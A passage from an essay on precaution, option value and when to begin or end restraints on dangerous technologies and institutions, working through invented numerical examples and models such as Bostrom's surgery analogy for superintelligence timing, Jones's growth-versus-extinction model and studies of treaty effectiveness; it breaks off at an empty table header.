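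On the invented scale, the value of a precaution depends heavily on the score for extinction. If the hazard has a probability of 10 percent and a precaution would remove it completely, carrying on without the precaution has an expected value of 90, so the precaution is worth up to 10 points. Someone who gives worse outcomes extra weight by squaring the probability of the better one would give up as many as 19. But if extinction scores minus one million, even a risk of one in ten thousand justifies giving up all 100 points, which would leave the survivors with nothing they value.

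Munthe considers two ways to limit precaution. One is to identify an option that is good enough, and to treat any further precaution as much harder to justify once that option is available. If people judge what is good enough by the size of the threat, the risk of extinction raises the standard until only total commitment meets it. They therefore need a standard that does not depend on the threat, such as a minimum of political freedom that no precaution may take away. Munthe's second, practical suggestion is to agree on stopping points in advance, because people are reluctant to begin vast projects with no end in sight and, once they have begun, keep finding reasons to continue. He admits that the exact points would be somewhat arbitrary. This seems a small fault compared with having no limit. The tendency to continue is a particular danger in an institution whose staff depend on it for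 their jobs.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Munthe concludes that we need a policy with a proper degree of precaution rather than a precautionary principle. Buchak's risk weighting, which the squared probability illustrates, is one way to express that degree. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this kind of risk aversion is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities. If so, caution does not have to end when the estimates improve, but there is always a limit to how much we should give up for it.

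### Who has to prove what

The weak form survives all these objections, and it applies to both sides. It forbids governments to reject a new institution merely because the hazard is unproven, or founders to ignore the risk of capture for the same reason. Each side must examine the dangers of its own proposal as well as those of the alternative. Officials have often treated a lack of proof as a reason to wait, so critics are wrong to call the weak form trivial on the grounds that everyone already follows it. With asbestos, officials waited until it was too late to prevent severe damage.

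Steel finds a pattern of such delays, and argues that supposed cases of excessive precaution mostly involved no regulation at all or mild rules that were easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. His evidence supports mild, reversible precautions much better than it supports a world authority. Regulators can reasonably prefer false alarms when they can withdraw a needless rule, but a needless world authority might refuse to disband.

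Burdens of proof also have a defensible role if both sides bear them, partly because they affect who looks for evidence. A company that can sell a product until somebody proves it dangerous has little reason to study the dangers, and may deliberately avoid doing so. The same is true of people who want to found an institution if they never have to explain how it might go wrong. Under a fair division, those who develop a dangerous technology would have to show that it is acceptably safe, and those who want new powers would have to show that weaker powers would not be enough and that others could take the new powers back. Constitutions already take this second kind of precaution by limiting a government's power before anyone has abused it.

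The standard of proof should be higher for steps that are harder to reverse, but it cannot be near-certainty, because neither side could meet that. Both sides may fail to meet even a lower standard, so people need to agree in advance on what happens in the meantime. A temporary restriction on the most dangerous work is easier to defend as the default than a permanent authority, provided it actually ends.

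## Decide when to act and how long a restraint should last

The decision rules compare options as though people had to choose once and for all. But governments can delay founding an institution until they know more, and delay launching a dangerous technology until it is safer. In both cases they remain exposed to some danger while they wait.

### Option value

Option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more, entered economics through two papers about the environment. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. If planners waited, they could still build the road later, but they could not get the forests back after cutting them down. He proved that people who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse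 to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made a similar case for postponing the development of land.

The second of those authors later set out the simplest version of the argument. In the model of Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, a landowner can develop now or wait one period, and nobody can undo development. At the start of the next period the owner learns what each use of the land is worth. An owner who ignores this picks the use with the better average, while an owner who waits can pick the better use in each case. If *D* and *P* are the later values of developing and preserving, and E means expected value, then:

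option value = E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

This is never negative, because choosing separately in each case cannot do worse than making one choice for all of them.

The owner may still lose something by waiting, such as a year's harvest, so waiting is worthwhile only if the option value exceeds that loss. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its handbook on cost–benefit analysis, points out that waiting is also pointless if nobody will learn anything. It describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as the forests' value to the rest of the world. It is therefore better to calculate option value than to assume it is large.

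### Waiting in the invented example

Suppose the hazard has a 30 percent probability, and capture has a 20 percent probability and scores 30 points. Founding the institution now is then worth 76.8 points, compared with 74.6 for reform and 70 for carrying on permanently.

Now suppose that governments can wait, and that by the end of the wait they will know for certain whether the hazard is real. If it isn't, they carry on and score 100. If it is, and the catastrophe has not happened yet, they found the institution and score 74 on average. Let *s* be the chance that the catastrophe happens during the wait if the hazard is real. Then:

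value of waiting = 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (1 − *s*) × 74 = 92.2 − 22.2*s*

If the catastrophe cannot happen during the wait, waiting is worth 92.2 points and the option value is 15.4. Waiting remains better than founding the institution now until *s* reaches about 69 percent. If a real hazard has a 5 percent chance of striking each year, *s* reaches that level in about 23 years, compared with about five years if the annual chance is 20 percent.

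The limit is lower when people are more confident that the hazard is real, because they are less likely to learn that they don't need the institution. It is about 30 percent if the hazard is 50 percent likely to be real, and 7 percent if it is 80 percent likely. These figures all use expected value. Under maximin, founding the institution now is better, because any chance of extinction during the wait gives waiting a worst score of 0.

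Governments can also reform existing bodies while they wait. Suppose reform lowers the score by the usual 2 points if there is no hazard, gives 20 points if the catastrophe happens during the wait, and does not affect the score of an institution founded later. Waiting with reform is then worth 90.8 − 16.2*s*. This is better than waiting without reform if *s* is above about 23 percent, and better than founding the institution now if *s* is below about 86 percent.

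Real evidence is seldom conclusive. Suppose a scientific programme either warns of a hazard or doesn't, and is right 90 percent of the time whether or not the hazard exists. If the catastrophe cannot happen during the wait, a warning raises the probability of the hazard from 30 to 79 percent, and the absence of a warning lowers it to about 5 percent. Governments will sometimes found an institution they didn't need and sometimes miss a real hazard, so waiting is worth less than it would be if the evidence were conclusive.

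| Accuracy of the warning | Value of waiting if *s* is 0 | Waiting beats founding now if *s* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92.2 | 69% |
| 90% | 88.4 | 58% |
| 80% | 84.8 | 44% |
| 70% | 81.7 | 28% |
| 50% (no information) | 76.8 | Never |

People who want to wait for better evidence should therefore say what evidence they expect, when it will arrive and how reliable it will be.

The opportunity to found the institution may also disappear. Baruch proposed his authority when only one country had the bomb, and three years later two did. If the hazard turns out to be real and nobody can found the institution any more, the best remaining option is reform, worth 20 points. Waiting is then worth at most 70 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 points, slightly less than founding the institution now, even with perfect information and no chance of catastrophe during the wait.

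A fairly small chance that the opportunity will last can reverse this. If *s* is 0, waiting is better if governments have more than a 5 percent chance of still being able to found the institution later. If *s* is 50 percent, that chance must be above 47 percent. Supporters who say "now or never" and opponents who assume the opportunity will last should therefore both explain why they expect that.

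### Why option value cuts both ways

The calculation so far assumes that nobody can dissolve the institution. Suppose instead that, if the hazard proves unreal, governments can dissolve a sound institution and return to 100 points, but cannot dissolve a captured one. Founding it now is then worth 82.4 points instead of 76.8, and waiting is better only if *s* is below 44 percent. If governments could also dissolve a captured institution and recover everything they had lost, founding it now would be worth 92.2 points. Waiting would be worth as much only if there were no chance of catastrophe in the meantime, so they would have no reason to wait. Anything that makes the institution easier to dissolve therefore weakens the case for waiting.

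Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whatever the landowner did. This may be true of a scientific question about the hazard, but it is less likely to be true of capture, since people learn how officials use new powers mainly by giving them some. People may therefore learn more from a small trial, such as inspections among a few willing states, than from waiting, provided the participants can end the trial.

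Sunstein observed that in climate policy both acting and waiting can be irreversible. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes from a model of climate policy that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. If they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point, acting early is better. Deciding when to adopt a new institution also involves judging whether people will learn enough before the danger arrives.

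### The marginal rule for restraints

Governments that restrain a dangerous technology need to know when to stop. Let *m* be the chance that the technology causes an irreversible catastrophe if developers launch it now, and *h* the yearly risk of catastrophe from everything else. Suppose that a successful launch would remove this background risk. Launching now succeeds with probability 1 − *m*. If another year of safety research would lower *m* by Δ, waiting a year and then launching succeeds with probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *m* + Δ). Waiting another year is therefore better when:

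(1 − *h*)(1 − *m* + Δ) > 1 − *m*

For a small *h*, this is approximately Δ > *h*(1 − *m*).

Under the marginal rule, the restraint continues as long as the technology's risk falls by more each year than the background risk of waiting that year. The factor 1 − *m* makes waiting slightly easier to justify, because a background catastrophe adds no loss in cases where the launch would have failed anyway. Bostrom credits a minimal model of this kind to Binder (2021), who weighed a state risk that accumulates over time against the one-time transition risk of launching superintelligence.

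Suppose the technology starts with a 20 percent risk, safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. The first year of waiting removes 2 percentage points of risk, far more than the background risk it adds. The yearly gain shrinks as the technology gets safer, and after 29 years, when the technology's risk is about 0.9 percent, it falls below the background risk. If the initial risk were 50 percent, people should wait longer but launch at about the same level of risk. The best time to launch depends on how fast the risk is falling, and a high initial risk matters mainly because it leaves more to remove.

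The rule has two weaknesses. It compares risks over only one year, so people following it would end a restraint during a few unproductive years even if a breakthrough were likely soon afterwards. In that case they should compare the total fall they expect in the launch risk with the total background risk over the whole wait. The rule also treats the background risk as fixed. If safety research made no progress, people following the rule would launch even at a 90 percent risk, because a constant hazard eventually destroys everyone who waits. But people who can reduce the background risk without launching, for example by reforming existing institutions, do not have to choose between launching at that risk and waiting under a constant hazard.

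### Bostrom's surgery model

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* applies this reasoning to individual lives by comparing the development of superintelligence to surgery. Ageing and disease correspond to the condition that will kill the patient without the operation, and about 170,000 people die every day. Waiting for a better surgeon makes sense only if the surgeon is likely to arrive in time.

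His simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine would give everyone the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

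(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the bound would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The table shows how long they should wait in his basic model, which counts every year of life equally.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
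|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk favour an early launch. In the 50 percent column, removing 1 percent of the risk each year doesn't make up for the people who would die while waiting. If researchers can remove 90 percent a year, they will have removed most of it in under two years. The longest wait comes at rates in between, when research is worth waiting for but takes a long time.

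Discounting future years at 3 percent usually lengthens the wait, because it reduces the value of the centuries people could gain much more than the value of the next few decades. With the death rates he uses, it lowers the 97 percent bound to about 44 percent. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner. For an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the wait is 9.4 years without discounting and 11.3 years with it. With discounting, the wait falls to 6.7 years if life after the launch would be twice as good, then rises to 8.4 years if each extra year of life also matters less than the one before.

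Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system they could launch, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the research. In one scenario, they remove risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent for a year, and much less after that. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. He therefore suggests developing the technology quickly and pausing just before full deployment.

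*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives some reason to pause earlier. It models when to begin a 12-month pause during a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities. If researchers keep everything they learn, the pause should begin immediately, even if safety research would be three times as productive at the end of the takeoff, because early knowledge reduces the risk at every dangerous step that follows. If half the knowledge becomes obsolete and later research is three times as productive, the best starting time is about nine months in. Even then, starting at the best time lowers the risk of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for starting immediately. Bostrom assumes a much larger jump in productivity, so part of the disagreement is about how much present safety research will help with later systems.

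He also models safety tests. The decision-maker does not know whether the initial risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or one of five levels in between, and learns a little from each test. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Expected utility rises in both because the decision-maker can launch early when the tests go well and wait when they go badly. This gain is again option value, and it disappears if the launch date would be the same whatever the results.

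### Objections to the surgery model

The model averages over people with very different interests. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He adds that giving priority to the worse off would shorten the wait further. He rejects the objection that the young have more to lose because someone who has lived 70 years has already had a full life. Much of what makes old age unattractive, he argues, is poor health, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

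This supports counting the old equally, but it does not remove the conflict. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has a death rate as low as the one Bostrom assumes after a successful launch. Waiting a year would barely reduce that person's chance of survival, while an early launch might kill them. The average therefore obscures the fact that launching early puts the young at risk partly for the sake of the old.

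The most serious objection is that the model counts only people alive now. One commenter on the paper argued that the same reasoning would have justified every earlier generation in gambling everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago had they followed it. Another pointed out that people also want their children to live happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he does not see this standpoint as the whole of ethics, but as one part of a more complex view that is therefore worth working out separately. He added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now.

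The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about extinction. Almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if the living remained happy. A supporter of Bostrom's approach cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But the model assumes that people consider the loss of all future generations irrelevant, and the survey does not show that.

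If future generations count, the balance can change completely. Bostrom himself argued in an earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste*, that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* disputes this argument but describes it fairly: the deaths and suffering caused by waiting seem negligible compared with the loss of everyone who might ever live. The marginal rule still applies on this view, but the background risk is now the chance of losing civilization instead of the much higher death rate of individuals.

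Each generation might also postpone the launch and leave it to the next. This does not happen in the basic model, because people wait until the risk falls to a certain level, not until a certain date. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, they launch when it reaches about 19 percent, whoever is alive by then. But the basic model gives everyone the same constant death rate. Bostrom describes how postponement could become endless if the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, because they would prefer to wait for decades, and by then a new group would have replaced them. People may also intend to launch but keep putting it off, like a swimmer hesitating to enter cold water. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent such delays, but he worries more about an international body with broad discretion over timing. Such a body should therefore commit in advance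 to conditions for lifting the restraint.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. But "swift to harbor" is advice about speed, and it depends on leaving out future generations. The 97 percent figure is only the point at which launching stops raising average life expectancy, not an acceptable risk of extinction.

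### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from economic growth. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction each year. He shows that society should keep using it until:

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ extinction risk = 10

For an average American today, the ratio on the left is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, because survival matters more to them relative to extra goods.

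The answer depends on how quickly extra goods lose their value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being approaches an upper limit, as in many standard economic models, society should stop using AI after four and a half years or less, with a total extinction risk of at most 4 percent. If the extinction risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, the ratio on the right is only 5, and society should stop immediately in both cases.

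In a second model the risk comes only once, when society adopts AI. With one common version of the upper limit, growth of 10 percent a year justifies a risk of at most 4.9 percent, and even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the maximum justified risk rises from 4.9 percent to 29 percent. Jones and Bostrom both find that most of the case for accepting a large risk comes from medicine, because longer lives do not lose their value the way extra goods do.

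Jones also includes future generations. With infinite consumption but no medical benefit, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30 to 91 percent, because future people would live longer too. However, the model offers only a choice between adopting AI and rejecting it. Jones says that it may be best to delay until nobody can lower the risk any further. His limits apply only at that point, so they do not show that society should accept such a gamble today.

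*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) measures how much consumption a society should give up to remove an extinction risk. In one case the long-run risk seems almost negligible, yet a planner would still give up a substantial share of consumption to remove it, especially if the planner is patient and AI makes the economy grow fast. This fits Jones's more cautious results, where rich people gain little from further growth and have much to lose.

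Slowing down, however, may not be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider a world in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. If humanity must pass through a dangerous period to reach a safe one, moving faster shortens the time in danger, and stopping at any level where some risk remains makes catastrophe certain eventually. They also argue that richer societies will pay more for safety, so the yearly risk may rise at first and then fall.

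This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but a weaker one against restraining a single technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that their result requires every source of danger and safety to speed up together. In their own counterexample, safety improves over time at a rate that doesn't depend on the pace of technological progress, so speeding up technology can make survival impossible. Supporters of a pause have a similar situation in mind, since they want safety research to continue while development of the dangerous technology is paused. The result is also about state risk. For transition risks, they find that speeding up has an ambiguous effect, and no effect if each experiment is equally dangerous whenever people carry it out.

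### Carlsmith's estimate

Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses the same comparison in a 2026 essay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent a year, slightly above Ord's estimate. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, further delay is worthwhile if each year of it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks delay could easily achieve this for years, though perhaps not for decades.

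Which end of the range applies depends on whose interests count. Take again a technology with a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year. Someone who considers only the deaths of existing people, who die at a rate of 0.75 percent a year, should stop waiting after 10 years, when the technology's risk is about 7 percent. Someone who considers only the survival of civilization, which faces a risk of 0.1 percent a year, should wait 29 years.

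Carlsmith also thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high. Bostrom derives 2.5 percent a year from an average of 40 remaining years, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75 percent a year. Most people now alive will die when they are old, so their death rate starts low, and Carlsmith's figure is better for short delays. If the rate stayed at 0.75 percent, Bostrom's wait of 9.4 years would grow to about 20. The true answer lies between the two, because the people alive today would age during the wait, so their death rate would rise.

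The estimate could change. Waiting will become more dangerous if AI raises the background risk by helping more people make biological weapons, and less dangerous if weaker AI systems help to defend against such weapons. Superintelligence might also leave some of the background risk in place, which would make an early launch less attractive.

Carlsmith criticizes supporters of restraint who would continue it even when the risk from AI is 1 percent or less, without asking how fast the risk is still falling. He is also wary of very high standards for ending a restraint, such as a formal proof of safety or near-complete consensus. Under the marginal rule, a restraint can become harmful long before anyone meets such a standard.

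His estimate is for an idealized restraint that binds everyone, starts and stops for good reasons, and has no side effects other than delay. A real restraint needs people to enforce it, and each year there is some chance that they will use their powers to rule permanently. If that chance is 0.4 percent a year, on top of the background risk of 0.1 percent, the restraint should last 14 years instead of 29.

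## Allow for failures nobody has foreseen

People who estimate an institution's risk can count only the failures they have thought of, and they may miss many. Unless they overrate the failures they did list, their estimate is too low. The shortfall is probably largest for an institution with no close precedent, because we learned most of what we know about how courts and central banks fail by watching them fail. If the institution is also hard to dissolve, its founders may discover the missing failures too late to do anything about them.

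The invented example has this fault because it assumes that the new institution can only stay sound or be captured. Every expected value calculated so far depends on that assumption.

### Unawareness and the incompleteness hypothesis

Decision theorists call this condition unawareness. Someone who is unaware of a possibility has never considered it, so it has no column in the table and no probability, not even a low one.

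In *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) turns the objection into what he calls the incompleteness hypothesis. Every formal model of a decision omits something relevant. According to the hypothesis, estimates from such models will generally be too optimistic, and more so the less people understand the problem.

Quiggin supports this by going through increasingly general decision theories. A planner who uses only the most likely projection ignores rare disasters. Expected value includes them, expected utility adds aversion to risk, and later theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes or allow for unknown probabilities. Risky options generally look worse with each step, so Quiggin infers that even the most general theory we have is probably too optimistic. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because several of the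 steps add caution without identifying any overlooked failure.

Nordhaus's example from nuclear safety is more convincing. In 1974 a study led by Norman Rasmussen traced the chains of events that could cause a reactor accident, and put the chance of a core meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Five years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Rasmussen's team had considered that general form of accident, but not the actual chain of problems, which included mistakes by the operators. Nordhaus used the industry's record instead of hypothetical chains of events, and estimated that accidents killing at least one person happen about 2,000 times per million reactor-years. The original study's estimate was 32.

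Choosing between options makes the bias worse. Suppose ten proposals are equally good, and analysts estimate the value of each with some random error. The highest estimate is probably too high, and errors tend to be largest for the proposals the analysts understand least. A poorly understood proposal may therefore rank first because they overrated it.

Quiggin points out that the hypothesis favours the status quo only if people understand the status quo better than the alternative. He thinks they do in the case of genetically modified crops, since farmers have long experience of conventional breeding. He thinks the opposite is true of climate change, because nobody has lived through a doubling of carbon dioxide, while the effects of cutting emissions are easier to predict. He prefers the practice of engineers, who calculate the best design and then add a substantial safety margin, and rejects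 the demand that innovators prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. In the invented example, if the hazard has a 30 percent probability, the new institution leads reform by 76.8 points to 74.6, which is a very small safety margin.

### Burke, Popper and the case for the status quo

Political thinkers made the same objection long before decision theorists did. *Conservatism, Epistemology, Risk and Mind* (O'Hara, 2014) quotes Edmund Burke, the critic of the French Revolution: "Criticism is almost baffled in discovering the defects of what has not existed". We discover a government's faults by living under it, so we can't see those of an imagined one until somebody has built it.

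In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued for "piecemeal" social engineering over the "utopian" kind, which remakes a whole society according to a plan. Piecemeal reformers change one thing at a time and compare the result with what they expected, so they can learn from their mistakes. When everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. However, small changes can interact in unexpected ways, so our ignorance is also a reason to worry about a long series of reforms.

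Ignorance alone also does not support caution, since an uncertain reform might turn out better than expected. In *Conservatism, Epistemology and Value*, O'Hara (2016) therefore adds the premise that people typically undervalue the present state of society. If so, reformers will often destroy something useful without knowing they had it. He concludes that innovators should bear the burden of proof, and that changes should be small, reversible where possible, and carefully evaluated before the next step. The added premise is open to dispute, since the survey of California electricity customers suggests that people can also overvalue an arrangement because they are used to it.

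*Analytic Conservatism* (Brennan and Hamlin 2004) gives a formal defence of a bias towards the status quo. *Analytic radicalism* (Taylor 2013) explains that this defence relies on a concave value function, which means that each further step away from the ideal does more harm than the one before. Suppose a society scores 100 at the ideal and loses *d*² points when it is *d* steps away. A society three steps away scores 91. A reform is equally likely to bring it to the ideal, where it scores 100, or leave it six steps away, where it scores 64. Its average distance from the ideal is still three steps, but its average score falls to 82. With a value function like this, even people who are neutral about risk should act as though they disliked it.

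Taylor shows that a right of exit can reverse this conclusion. If people can leave a failed system for one that scores 85, the reform leads to a score of either 100 or 85, an average of 92.5, and is worth trying. Radical experiments are therefore easier to justify in a city or a small country than worldwide, since nobody can move away from a world authority.

*Analytic conservatism and analytic radicalism* (Brooks, 2015) identifies unstated assumptions in this debate. The numerical example obviously assumes that the reform is as likely to do harm as good. Supporters of a new institution will deny this, and the curve alone is not enough to refute them. In a later paper, *Practical conservatism*, Brennan and Hamlin look for a defence in the role of conventions in political life. A new authority would at first have few conventions of its own to rely on.

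### How likely must an unforeseen failure be?

We can calculate how likely an unforeseen failure must be to change the decision, even though we can't describe the failure. Suppose the new institution has a probability *u* of failing in some unlisted way that scores 0. With a 30 percent hazard, its expected value is 76.8(1 − *u*), which falls below reform's 74.6 when *u* exceeds about 2.9 percent. If the unlisted failure scores 30, as capture does, *u* must exceed about 4.7 percent.

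Good surprises are possible too, but they have less room to change the score because the institution already scores fairly well. A surprise that raises its score from 76.8 to 100 adds 23.2 points, while one that lowers it to 0 removes 76.8. The good surprise would have to be more than three times as likely as the bad one to offset it.

The calculation so far leaves out unlisted failures of reform, but a reformed agency could also fail in an unexpected way, and so could governments that carry on as before. If all three options have the same chance of an unlisted failure that scores 0, each expected value shrinks by the same proportion and the ranking stays the same, however large that chance is. The table shows how likely an unlisted failure of the new institution must be for reform to win, if reform and carrying on each have the chance of unlisted failure given at the top of the column.

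| Probability of the hazard | Other options: 0% | Other options: 5% | Other options: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 8% | 13% |
| 40% | 13% | 17% | 21% |
| 50% | 22% | 26% | 30% |

In the first row, the new institution does worse than reform once its chance of an unlisted failure is about 3 percentage points higher than reform's. This gap is about the same whether reform's own chance is 0 or 10 percent, so the result depends almost entirely on the difference between the two chances. The objection is much weaker when the hazard is more likely, because the new institution then has a bigger lead over reform.

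*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes the same point with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping it would destroy the world. But there is no plausible way for that to happen, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses balance out. Opponents of an institution should therefore explain why it is more likely than the alternatives to fail in some unforeseen way. Three such reasons are that it has no precedent, would act everywhere at once, and would be hard to dissolve.

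### The chance that the analysis is wrong

The same paper offers a way to estimate *u*. Its formula is the general version of the earlier calculation for a one-in-a-billion risk, and separates the case where the analysis is sound from the case where it is flawed:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the designers estimate the chance of a fatal unlisted failure at one in 10,000. If their analysis has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw, and such a flaw would make a fatal failure 30 percent likely, the overall chance is about 3 percent, enough to change the decision in the invented example. If the flaw would make a fatal failure only 5 percent likely, the overall chance is about 0.5 percent and the new institution is still the better choice. The lower figure seems more realistic to the extent that badly designed institutions are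 more often ineffective than disastrous.

A flaw rate of 10 percent is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and find mistakes in all three. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Analyzing a new institution involves little difficult arithmetic, but it relies on a theory of how states and officials behave, which is far less reliable than a theory in physics.

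Even so, their main example comes from physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists calculated that the yearly risk of it destroying the Earth was below two in a billion. They argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying anything. The calculation took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. If such collisions did destroy planets, only people on the surviving planets could make it. Their corrected estimate was under one in a trillion, so the physicists' conclusion was right despite the flaw.

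The adjustment is small when the original estimate is substantial. If designers put the chance of capture at 20 percent, and it would be 50 percent in the one case in ten where their analysis is flawed, the overall chance rises only to 23 percent. Very high estimates should come down. If someone puts *b*, the risk of carrying on, at 95 percent, but there is a 20 percent chance that the argument is flawed and the risk would then be 10 percent, the overall estimate should be 78 percent.

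Additional arguments help if they can be right when the first one is wrong. Ord and colleagues praise a study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could make dangerous black holes. It argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate, that any that didn't couldn't shed their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. The designers of an institution could likewise check an argument about incentives against the record of similar bodies. If three arguments each had an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong only one time in a thousand. But analysts from the same movement or ministry probably share assumptions, which would make that figure much too low.

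### What happened to treaties and constitutions

The largest record of how well international agreements work comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), who reviewed 224 quantitative studies of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones. They found that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects.

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, reports that treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help, unlike provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency.

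Some treaties may have done harm. Researchers associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with worse human rights practices and, surprisingly, with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. People drafting a treaty could easily overlook this kind of failure.

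These results are mainly relevant to *n*, the chance that the original danger still causes a catastrophe under the new institution. In the invented example, a sound institution always contains the hazard. If it instead has a probability *f* of proving useless, and so scores 0 when the hazard is real, its expected value is 76.8 − 20.4*f*. That is lower than the value of reform once *f* exceeds about 11 percent, and lower than the value of carrying on once *f* exceeds about 33 percent. If reform had the same probability of proving useless, the first threshold would rise to about 15 percent.

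We cannot take *f* directly from the review, though. Some treaties may have worked even though the average effect was near zero, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have not studied some of them well enough. A treaty that guards against a rare catastrophe might also show no effect, because the catastrophe probably would not have happened during the study anyway. Most treaties rely on their members to carry out their own promises, while Baruch's authority would have owned the dangerous plants. The review is therefore a better guide to a weak agreement than to a body with real powers. It also suggests a trade-off, because enforcement makes an institution more likely to work but more dangerous in the wrong hands.

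National constitutions may be a closer comparison for an institution that has to govern. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that a typical constitution written since 1789 lasted about 19 years before the country replaced it. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were detailed and easy to adapt, and if many groups had helped make them.

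If half of all constitutions end within 19 years and the chance of ending is the same every year, about one in six lasts 50 years and one in 40 lasts a century. This is discouraging for anyone who wants an institution to contain a state risk, such as the risk from nuclear arsenals, for generations. But Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton measured how long constitutions lasted, not how well they worked. A country may replace its constitution peacefully because it has found a better one, and an oppressive constitution may last a long time.

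The short lives of constitutions suggest that a new institution may stop working. They are weaker evidence against lock-in, where nobody can stop the institution, because national governments have foreign rivals who may help to bring them down, and a world authority would have none.

### How a pause in AI development could backfire

Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence lists 14 ways a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The table groups them by mechanism.

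| Mechanism | What could happen |
|---|---|
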